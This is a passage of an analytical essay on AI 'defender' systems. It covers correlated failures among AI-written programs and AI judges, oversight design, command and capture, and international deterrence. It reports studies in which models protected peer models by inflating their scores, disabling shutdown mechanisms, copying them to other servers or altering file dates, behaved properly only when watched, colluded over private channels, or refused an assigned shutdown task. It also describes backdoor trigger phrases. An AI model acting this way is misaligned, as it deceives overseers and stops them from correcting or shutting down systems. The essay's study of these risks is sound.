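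Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if all three are on a line. More than one student checked for only one of those values. Experience didn't prevent shared faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

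Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small program. They concluded that having several versions may add less reliability than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. It is also hard to establish by testing that versions fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written for NASA, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the level of reliability that life-critical software needs.

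Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same job to AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They made 69 attempts with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. At least two of those 48 programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

That is nearly four times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students, but the lower ratio doesn't show that AI programs fail more independently than human ones. Roughly three quarters of the 115 come from one program that failed 10,469 times and so was bound to overlap with others by chance. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times more common than expected. Most of them came from one mistake. The programs needed to find the smallest circle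 around three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be bigger.

Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. More than two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, and none more than 419. As the common-cause model predicts, voting removed most of the isolated mistakes, including those of the worst program, but left the shared mistake almost untouched.

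Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

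### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI systems that check one another usually answer questions or judge behaviour, so their errors on such tasks matter more here than the faults in programs they write. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

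Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. So a government that buys checkers from two companies may be getting nearly the same checker twice without knowing it.

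Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. They compared 130 models and adjusted for accurate models agreeing more often because they are right more often. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the researchers don't know what causes it.

They also had AI models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A defender might likewise overlook dangerous mistakes made by systems that resemble it. By the same reasoning,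 those systems would be poor judges of whether the defender had gone wrong.

Several studies from 2026 measure how much a panel of such AI judges is worth. They use a formula for *effective votes*, the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much evidence as the panel:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

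Extra judges soon stop helping. With a correlation of 0.4, even an infinite number of judges is worth only 2.5 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) got about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) got about two from 32. (The correlations differ from task to task, so a bigger panel can even score lower than a smaller one.)

Buying from several leading companies may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the strongest judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini judges. *SynthAVE* found a lower correlation between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but 0.34 is still far from independence.

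Mixing strong and weak models provided more independent evidence. Six leading models were worth 1.88 independent votes, and adding five open-weight ones raised this to 3.83. The mixed panel didn't always make the most accurate decisions, because some of its judges were weaker. Still, a weaker system that fails differently could be a more useful check on a powerful defender than another strong one.

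These results come from exam questions and labelling tasks. Some of the shared errors may be faults in the tests, since a wrong answer key marks every model that answers correctly as wrong. Models can also share factual mistakes without sharing goals. Two systems that both get a geometry question wrong might still differ in whether they would attack a hospital. But developers also copy one another's methods for training models to behave well, so it would be unwise to assume that failures of behaviour aren't correlated too.

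### Checkers that protect one another

A system can also notice a danger and not report it. If a checker spots 90% of the faults in another system but reports only half of those, people learn about 45% of them.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested whether AI models would protect each other. One model had to evaluate another or look after the files that contained it, and doing the job properly would get the other model shut down or deleted. Nobody asked the first model to protect the other, and it learned only how the two had worked together in the past.

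All eight models in the study sometimes protected another model by raising its scores, disabling its shutdown mechanism, or copying it to another server. Some behaved properly only when they expected people to be watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 99.7% of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with. In another scenario, Gemini 3 Pro was supposed to move only recent files off a server, but it changed the date on the other model's file so that the file would qualify. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, saying that the shutdown would be unethical.

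An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false report, because people find out about the refusal and can give the job to another system. But people could still die if a defender refused to act during an attack.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models did this. The models might have been playing a role, imitating patterns in their training data, or applying a rule against causing harm too broadly. Shortly before, researchers at Google DeepMind had reported that models almost never schemed to save *themselves* unless the instructions stressed how important their goal was. Song said her team's instructions contained no such emphasis.

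A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, retested five of the eight models. It mostly confirmed that models give more protection to those they have worked well with, but some rates were very different, including those for Gemini 3 Flash, which differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Potter's team also got different results when they retested that model. The 99.7% rate is therefore not a stable property of Gemini or of AI models in general.

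The replication also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. The models protected the human about as much as the AI system. This is evidence that the models are generally reluctant to get anyone shut down or fired, rather than loyal to other AI systems. If so, it might help to have the checker report only what it found and let someone else decide whether to shut the system down, though the checker might still guess what its report would lead to.

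A good history of cooperation increased the protection. This is a problem for a defender network because defenders that have worked together for years, like the ones in Bengio's plan, would have such a history. Rotating them between partners might reduce the problem, but they would then know each other's normal behaviour less well.

None of the models in these experiments had to protect people from a real danger, so they might behave differently if the other system were attacking a power grid. But the Hugging Face agents helped one another in a real attack, even though they recognised it as unethical.

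Systems could also start colluding simply because they can talk in private. *Colosseum* (2026) studied this in groups of AI agents that were supposed to cooperate on shared tasks. Opening a secret channel between two ordinary agents changed both their messages and how much their actions benefited the pair, although nobody had prompted them to collude. Measuring actions as well as messages is sensible because colluding agents could keep their messages innocent.

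### How a defender could weaken the others

The checks among AI systems are therefore weaker than you would expect from the number of systems, but even two effective votes are much better than one. A defender could weaken these checks further in four ways, even if it isn't malicious.

A defender could weaken that safety by disabling the systems able to check it. A system strong enough to stop the defender is also strong enough to be dangerous, and the defender's job is to deal with dangerous systems. Suppose the defender has 40 units of computing power and ten other systems have 10 each, for a total of 100. If the defender shuts down three of them as suspicious and limits four more to half their strength, the others' total falls to 50, and their lead over the defender shrinks from 60 units to 10. Each decision might look reasonable by itself. The power-capping policeman would do this by design,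 because it keeps every other system below a limit that doesn't apply to it.

The other systems, and the people who run them, could also become less watchful. A company that believes the defender will stop every attack has less reason to pay for its own monitoring. Suppose the five checkers from the start of this section still miss things independently but, after years of neglect, each misses 50% of dangers instead of 10%. All five would then miss about 3% of dangers, compared with one in 100,000 before. The loss would be even greater if they copied the defender's verdict instead of checking for themselves, because only one independent check would remain.

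A defender's flaws can also become everyone's flaws. If every hospital and bank installs its repairs and blocks whatever is on its threat list, a mistake in the repairs or the list reaches all of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals and airlines. Nobody had attacked these customers, who trusted the software to protect them. An AI defender would create the same dependence on a larger scale, and it might have a blind spot that nobody notices until an attacker uses it.

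The defender would also be a more valuable target than any other system, because an attacker who took it over would gain power over all the systems it protects, while taking over one of a hundred equal systems would give only a hundredth of their combined power. Criminals, spies and uncontrolled AI systems would therefore put far more effort into attacking the defender than into attacking any ordinary system. If 20 groups each had an independent 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one succeeded. The defender would need much better security than the systems it protects just to be as safe as they are.

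These four effects depend on the design. A defender that only repairs software can't shut down its rivals, although its mistakes could still spread widely. Several defenders under separate control are less tempting to capture, because capturing one doesn't give control of the others, but they can still share a flaw.

### A defender that keeps the others apart

Supporters of a defender can reply that independent systems may not stay independent without one. One of them could overpower the rest, as the first AGI does in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model when it has a long enough lead. A defender that prevented this would preserve the diversity that its critics value, much as competition authorities prevent monopolies. AI systems and their owners would also have less reason to strike first if they trusted the defender to stop others from attacking.

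This reply is strong if the balance would not last long without a defender. Suppose that without one, there is a 5% chance each year that one system takes over. The chance of a takeover within 20 years is then 64%. Now suppose a defender cuts the yearly risk to 1% but has a 1% chance each year of itself taking over. The chance of a takeover by either within 20 years is about 33%, so independent systems would probably last longer with the defender.

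But the reply deals mainly with the checks the other systems have on each other. A thousand roughly equal systems could remain under a guardian, unable to dominate one another or to stop the guardian. Their variety would still be good for competition, science and personal freedom, but it wouldn't protect anybody if the guardian went wrong, and the systems would stay independent only as long as the guardian allowed it.

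We can better judge whether a defender preserves safety by asking which groups of the surviving systems could stop it, and whether they would notice in time that they needed to. The number of systems that survive is a poor measure.

### Putting numbers on the trade-off

A simple formula can combine the benefit of a defender with the danger it adds. It needs four numbers:

- r is the risk of catastrophe without a defender.
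- e is the share of that risk that a working defender removes.
- q is the chance that the defender goes wrong.
- c is the chance that the other systems and people stop it if it does.

The risk of catastrophe with the defender is then:

q × [(1 − c) + c × r] + (1 − q) × (1 − e) × r

The part before the middle plus sign covers a defender that goes wrong. If nobody stops it, that counts as a catastrophe in the formula. If somebody stops it, people have no defender and face the original risk r. The part after the plus sign covers a defender that works, which leaves only the share of the risk that it can't remove.

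Nobody knows the real values, so the numbers below are illustrative. They are based on assumed values of 20% for the risk without a defender and 20% for the chance that the defender goes wrong.

| Defender | Risk removed (e) | Chance others stop it (c) | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 20% |
| Moderate, and nobody can stop it | 75% | 0% | 24% |
| Moderate, and others can often stop it | 75% | 50% | 16% |
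| Strong, and others can rarely stop it | 95% | 10% | 19% |
| Perfect when it works, and nobody can stop it | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The moderate defender makes people less safe if nobody can stop it, and safer if others can stop it half the time. It breaks even when others have a 25% chance of stopping it. The strong defender removes more of the original risk, but it is worse overall than a moderate defender that others can often stop, because it has made itself so hard to stop.

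With these values of r and q, one percentage point of e is worth as much as one percentage point of c. The strong defender gains 20 points of e and loses 40 points of c, so it loses twice as much as it gains. An extra point of ability to stop the defender is worth more than an extra point of effectiveness whenever q is larger than r, that is, whenever the defender is more likely to go wrong than the world is without it.

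The last row of the table implies that even a perfect defender that nobody can stop is worth having only if its chance of going wrong is smaller than the risk it removes. Somebody who proposes such a defender for a world with a 5% risk must show that it has less than a 5% chance of going wrong. If the risk without a defender is 50%, the standard is much easier to meet, and even the moderate defender that nobody can stop would cut the total risk to 30%. Much of the disagreement about defenders may therefore be about how dangerous the world is without one.

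The formula favors the defender by assuming that people face only the original risk again after they stop it. That risk could be higher if everyone has neglected their own security in the meantime. If it were 50% instead of 20%, the total risk with the moderate, stoppable defender would rise from 16% to 19%, and most of the defender's benefit would be gone. The formula also leaves out the fight to stop the defender, which could do a lot of damage.

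Shared flaws affect c most. It has to be the chance of stopping the defender *when it has gone wrong*, and whatever made it go wrong may have affected the other systems too. If half of the defender's possible failures come from a training method that all the strong systems share, and those systems fail along with it, c can't be higher than 50%, however many strong systems there are. Systems with a different origin would help even if they were weaker, and so would people who can cut the power.

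At least c is easier to measure than a failure rate of one in 100,000. Testers could build a version of the defender with a planted flaw, run it in an isolated copy of the real environment, and see whether the other systems and their operators notice the flaw and stop it. If they stopped it in 50 of 100 exercises, the true rate under those conditions would probably be between 40% and 60%. However, testers can only plant flaws they have thought of, and the other systems might realise it is an exercise. A real failure would probably be harder to stop, so a score of 10% would be a good reason to reject the design, and testers should be somewhat cautious even about a score of 90%.

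## Who commands the defender, and what limits it

People can stop a faulty defender only if someone has the authority to command it, and whoever has that authority can abuse it. Its designers therefore have to decide whose orders it takes and what the law lets it do. They also need a way to end its power and a plan for rival states, which may see it as a weapon.

### Whose orders it takes

The company that built the defender could command it. Its engineers know the model and can read its logs, so they could respond within minutes. However, they would often have to judge their own employer's products. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the first alert. A company also has no authority over other people's computers.

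A government has that authority, at least within its borders, and in a democracy voters can replace it. But it could use the defender against opposition parties or other countries. A coalition of governments would be harder to capture, because an aspiring dictator would have to win over several of them. It would also be slower. The attack on Hugging Face spread within hours, so the members would have to agree beforehand on what the defender may do without asking them. (Bengio's independent labs were an attempt to spread command across countries without putting governments in charge.)

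The defender could also take orders from nobody, as Yudkowsky's Sysop would. This would prevent people from misusing it by bribing or threatening its commanders, but it would also leave nobody able to correct its mistakes.

A corrigible defender serves whoever takes control of its commanders, but people can't correct a defender that resists command. Suppose that over ten years there is a 10% chance that somebody takes control of the commanders and a 30% chance that the defender develops a serious fault. A corrigible defender exposes people mainly to the first risk, and one that ignores all orders exposes them to the second. On these figures, the corrigible defender is safer. Somebody who trusted the engineers and distrusted the government would use different figures and might reach the opposite conclusion.

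A compromise would be a defender that obeys most orders but refuses a few, such as an order to attack its own country's parliament. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a similar guarantee as a way for the United States to reassure other countries about its AI. They point out that nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and that anyone with a model's files can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The people allowed to correct the defender will have those files, so they could retrain it to stop refusing and present the change as a correction.

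The defender's makers could try to ensure that every later version keeps the same refusals. Patell and Guest warn that this would deliberately weaken people's ability to change an AI's goals, which they may need to prevent accidents. It could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

It seems more practical to separate the right to stop the defender from the right to direct it. If a criminal gained the right to stop it, people would lose protection for a while, which is serious during an attack. Gaining the right to direct it would be worse, because the criminal could use it as a weapon. A few people acting together could therefore be allowed to stop the defender, while choosing new targets or retraining it would require much wider agreement.

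### How a small group could capture it

A leader who wants to seize power illegally usually needs help from thousands of people, and any of them can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A strong defender could remove this obstacle, because it might be able to track the leader's opponents, cut their communications and direct drones without any soldier's agreement.

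The simplest way to capture a defender is to openly order it to change whom it obeys. A president or chief executive could, perhaps during an emergency, order it to answer to them personally instead of to an institution with rules. This is easier when the defender is better at following orders.

The defender could also have a secret loyalty. An engineer or a spy might train it to behave normally until it receives a certain phrase, and then to obey whoever sent the phrase. If the phrase is six words picked at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possibilities. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 30 million years. Testers would have a better chance of finding the loyalty by examining the training data, the code and the records of who changed them.

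A group with sole access to the strongest AI might not need the AI to have any special loyalty to it in order to seize power. Staff at a developer could use thousands of copies to plan a takeover before outsiders knew the model existed. The commanders of a defender would have this kind of advantage by design if secrecy rules kept comparable systems from everyone else.

To prevent open capture, the defender's rules and the contracts for its use can forbid it to help anyone seize power and require it to tell the courts and the legislature about any order to do so. Guarding against secret loyalties requires tight security during training and inspections by several outside teams. The best protection against exclusive access is to give comparable AI to the bodies meant to check the executive. A government can also buy its military AI from several suppliers and divide control of it, so that no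 small group directs enough of it to carry out a coup.

These measures also help against a misaligned defender. People who use AI to stage a coup have to trust it with a lot of power, and can't easily have other people check it. An AI with goals of its own could use this to keep the power for itself. But the measures would do little against a leader who already controls the legislature and the courts, since the reports and the extra copies of the AI would then go to the leader's allies.

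### What the law lets it do

A defender that reliably obeys its owners will have to stay within the law, because they are liable for what it does. An uncontrolled AI can break into servers, hire helpers with stolen money and blackmail officials. If the two are otherwise equal, the defender is at a serious disadvantage.

Obeying the law may also give the defender advantages over uncontrolled AIs. It can rent data centres openly, call the police and ask banks to freeze accounts, and people are more likely to believe its warnings. Having to act lawfully is the greatest handicap when an attack takes minutes and permission takes days. It also matters if an uncontrolled AI gains power entirely through persuasion and legal business deals, because the police would have no grounds for stopping it.

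Governments could relax the law for a defender, but citizens would then have less protection from the defender. A defender that broke the law without permission could cause a public backlash, which would probably be bigger if the defender were more powerful. In an extreme case, the defender might have to take over the country to keep operating even slightly outside the law.

None of this matters much if the uncontrolled system's owner wants help, because the defender can then switch the system off. But the owner may not believe the system is dangerous, or may even want it to take power. Suppose such an owner's agent runs on rented servers abroad and is breaking into hospitals in the defender's country. The defender's options depend on which kind of organisation it belongs to.

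| Legal form | What it could do without the owner's consent | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private security company | Keep the agent out of hospitals that hired it, and repair their systems | Few powers outside its clients' own computers |
| Police | Investigate the break-ins, seize machines at home and ask foreign police for help | Needs a suspected crime, and its powers stop at the border |
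| Army | Disable the foreign servers, if the law of war permits it | Usually can't act against its own citizens, and the other country may see an act of war |
| Security service | Secretly sabotage the agent, at home or abroad | Discovery could cause an international crisis, and secrecy can hide abuse |
| Sovereign | Whatever the constitution allows, including giving orders to the other four | Hardly anyone is left who could overrule it |

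A sovereign defender would be an AI that has taken over the functions of a state, or that advises the head of government so closely that the effect is much the same. If it didn't answer to any politician, it might need its own democratic mandate, and it's unclear whether voters would accept that.

A security company and the police could handle most of the hospitals' problem. The company would keep the agent out while the police went after its owner. Getting help from abroad is the slow part, but agreements that let one country's police act quickly at another's request would speed it up without involving an army. A guardian would need more than these two forms, because it is supposed to stop uncontrolled systems everywhere, whether or not the local government agrees.

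### Public bodies with a similar task

In autumn 2026, the United States set up several bodies that could plausibly command a defender one day, although their announced tasks don't include running one. The closest is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced on 4 October. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI in general.) According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the task force will review how federal agencies find out about breaches, jailbreaks and other AI failures, and recommend better responses, including some under powers the government already has. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes its job as coordination, unlike a conventional regulator's.

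The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members agreed to commission a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability", but discussed no new laws or rules. One member, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of incidents.

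The chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he says that companies are responsible if their AI hacks a website. In an early and fairly minor case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Clayton said that officials told the company to help those affected, repair their systems and prevent a repeat. He cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory incident reports. Such a rule would help only when companies know what their agents are doing. OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face until about a week after it ended, so it couldn't have reported it sooner.

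On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which is closer to the police form. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases across the department, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that misuse AI. An AI that escaped without anybody breaking the law might not fit any of these categories.

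The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. If it commanded a defender on those terms, neither Congress nor the courts would be in the chain of command. It is also meant to keep the United States ahead of the rest of the world in AI. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of America's adversaries.

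### How rivals might respond

Those adversaries may worry more about the second job than the first. In November 2026, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and the office's head described its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). If the same government built a defender, other countries could easily see it as part of this effort. A private company's defender might seem no less threatening. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

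Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when one state gets close to dominance in AI, its rivals will want to stop it because it might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them. The rivals will threaten to sabotage the project, and this threat should deter any state from seeking dominance. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

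The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying on the project, then bribe insiders or use hackers to covertly disrupt the training. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, a program built to secretly sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. The next step would be an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply. After that, the state could bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that moving the computers deep underground wouldn't help much, because construction could take three to five times as long and insiders could still sabotage the project.

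MAIM is an alternative to a guardian, and is meant to prevent projects of that kind. It is attractive in some ways because it keeps several powers able to stop one another. If a defender went wrong, a rival state might be able to disable it, which would raise c in the trade-off formula. But rivals could also disable a defender that was working well, and leave people unprotected.

Even a more modest defender could upset the balance. A shield against nuclear missiles can threaten other countries, because its owner could strike first and then block whatever they had left to fire back. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such shields. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that states won't fortify their largest data centres. But protecting computers from sabotage is a large part of a defender's job. If it could keep every spy and hacker out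 of its owner's AI projects, the threat that MAIM relies on would be much weaker.

States could agree that their defenders won't protect the biggest AI projects from other states. That would be hard to arrange because a criminal gang and an intelligence agency can get in through the same flaw, and a defender that repairs it keeps both out.

MAIM also depends on states recognising a bid for dominance. A government judging a project from the outside may attack a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to reduce this risk. AI systems might carry them out and report only whether a data centre is following the rules, without revealing its secrets. They also suggest off-switches that several states control jointly. Estimates of how likely preventive attacks are span a very wide range, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

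Deterrence also doesn't deal with an AI that has already spread to thousands of computers, or with terrorists who don't care whether anyone retaliates. A world that relied on MAIM would still need some defence against both.

### Telling defence from a bid for dominance

Patell and Guest want the United States to consider reassuring its rivals. Under their strategy of *restraint*, the United States would show that it wouldn't threaten other countries' survival even if its AI made that easy. They think this would be very difficult if a rival were sure that the United States was about to become dominant and wanted to use its power, but more feasible if the rival had doubts.

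Some made-up numbers show why. A rival government counts the loss of its independence as 100 units of harm and the war that would follow sabotage as 20. If sabotage is certain to work, the rival does better to carry it out whenever it sees more than a 20% chance of losing its independence. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can make a country dominant, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 90% chance that the United States would then abuse its position. The product is 22.5%, so the rival commits sabotage. If reassurance lowers the chance of abuse from 90% to 60%, the product falls to 15% and the rival holds back. But if the rival is already certain about the first two, the United States would have to bring the chance of abuse below 20%.

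Aggressive governments can fake most signs of good intentions. They have even more reason than peaceful ones to avoid a preventive attack on themselves, because they expect to gain more from dominance. Both kinds of government would therefore pay to look peaceful, so such spending proves little. A promise backed by a penalty works only if the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it. A government that values dominance at $50 trillion wouldn't be deterred by the loss of a $1 trillion deposit. A government's intentions may also change after an election or once it has become dominant.

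Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. This makes the deposit less of a sacrifice, because the owner can keep using the chips, but an aggressive state might try to take them back by force.

Their most relevant idea for a defender is the *active shield*, which they credit to Drexler. This is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It has to recognise an attack correctly, but its owner could fake one to unlock it, and an enemy could disguise a real one to keep it locked. A geographic limit is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

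A geographic limit could apply to a defender network if each defender worked only on its own country's computers, but it would prevent a guardian from doing its job. Even for a network, the limit would be harder to enforce than for a missile, since a program can send commands through many countries at once.

Other countries can't judge a defensive project by its stated purpose. They can't judge it by its abilities either, because an AI that finds flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit. Patell and Guest add that rivals would have to rule out secret AI systems, and that even a peaceful system's research could lead to new weapons.

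How the owner uses the defender is better evidence. If the owner promptly publishes fixes for software that everyone uses, its rivals become safer and it gives up some ways of attacking them. If it stores the flaws and publishes nothing, its rivals have good reason to worry. They can also check whether the defender operates outside its owner's territory, and whether foreign inspectors can see which model is running and help stop it. Good answers to all of these wouldn't rule out a bid for dominance, but they would make one harder to carry out in secret.

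### How its power ends

The simplest limit is a fixed term, after which the defender shuts down. Goertzel's AI nanny also had a fixed term, but it would then have handed its power to another AI. People might find a way around such a limit. Under American law, a president who uses force without Congress's approval generally has to end the hostilities within 60 days. Patell and Guest recount that in 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya didn't count as "hostilities", so the limit didn't apply. A defender's commanders could likewise claim that it was only monitoring networks and the term covered only attacks.

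A fixed term is failing if the commanders start to redefine what it covers, or if nobody has planned for what happens after it ends. Hospitals and power companies that have let their own security decline will ask for an extension, and they may be right to. To avoid this dependence, a government could switch the defender off in one region for a day every few months and repair whatever stops working.

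A renewal vote lets people keep a defender that they still need, but the result can depend on what happens if the vote fails. Slightly more than a third of the voters can keep the defender going forever if ending its power takes a two-thirds majority, or end it if continuing takes two thirds. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also required a vote to continue, since United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Under such a rule, a minority could shut a defender down in the middle of an attack, or demand favours for not doing so.

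Renewal votes stop limiting the defender when the voters get all their information about the threat from the defender or its commanders, or when most of the voters can't see the evidence. Patell and Guest describe a similar weakness in the American rules on covert action. The president can limit reports on an operation to eight senior members of Congress, and can keep the rest of the intelligence committees uninformed after 180 days by stating that extraordinary circumstances still apply.

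Split keys give several people or institutions a share in each decision. Suppose there are five key holders. In any year, each has a 5% chance of losing control of the key to an attacker, and in an emergency each has a 20% chance of being out of reach. If these events are independent, the number of keys needed for an order makes a large difference:

| Keys needed, out of five | Chance in a year that attackers get enough keys | Chance that the holders can't give the order in time |
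| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 67% |

Requiring two keys to stop the defender would be sensible, since attackers would rarely get both and the holders could nearly always act. Four would suit an order to attack a new target or to retrain the defender. With four required, the holders would fail to authorise an urgent attack about a quarter of the time, but the defender could keep blocking intrusions and repairing software while it waited.

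The calculation no longer holds if one person appointed all five holders and can replace them, because capturing that person may be enough to get every key. Nuclear weapons have locks that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation, but as Patell and Guest note, these locks restrain individuals, not the military as a whole. It is a bad sign if holders leave their keys with a single office for convenience or approve every request within seconds.

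A shutdown could also be automatic. Patell and Guest describe a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when sensors detect that their owner has attacked first. Nobody would have to find the courage to use it, but an enemy who faked the signal could disarm the country. For a defender, an automatic pause that the key holders can lift seems safer than an automatic shutdown that destroys it.

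Outside auditors can find out who gave the defender orders, whether it stayed within its limits, and whether the model in use is the one they tested. This last check matters because the defender's commanders could retrain the model after the audit. Auditors also need records that neither the defender nor its commanders can alter, but secrecy can block their access. For some of the Pentagon's most secret programmes, the defence secretary can restrict information to a handful of people on each relevant congressional committee. Patell and Guest suggest banning such restrictions for programmes that use AI to develop weapons, and the same ban could apply to a defender.

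One warning sign in an audit is that the commanders decide what the auditors may see, as OpenAI did when it chose the period that outside investigators could examine after the Hugging Face attack. Another is that the auditors rely mainly on an AI from the same family as the defender, which may share its blind spots. The most serious is that the commanders keep the defender running without repairing a dangerous fault the auditors have reported.
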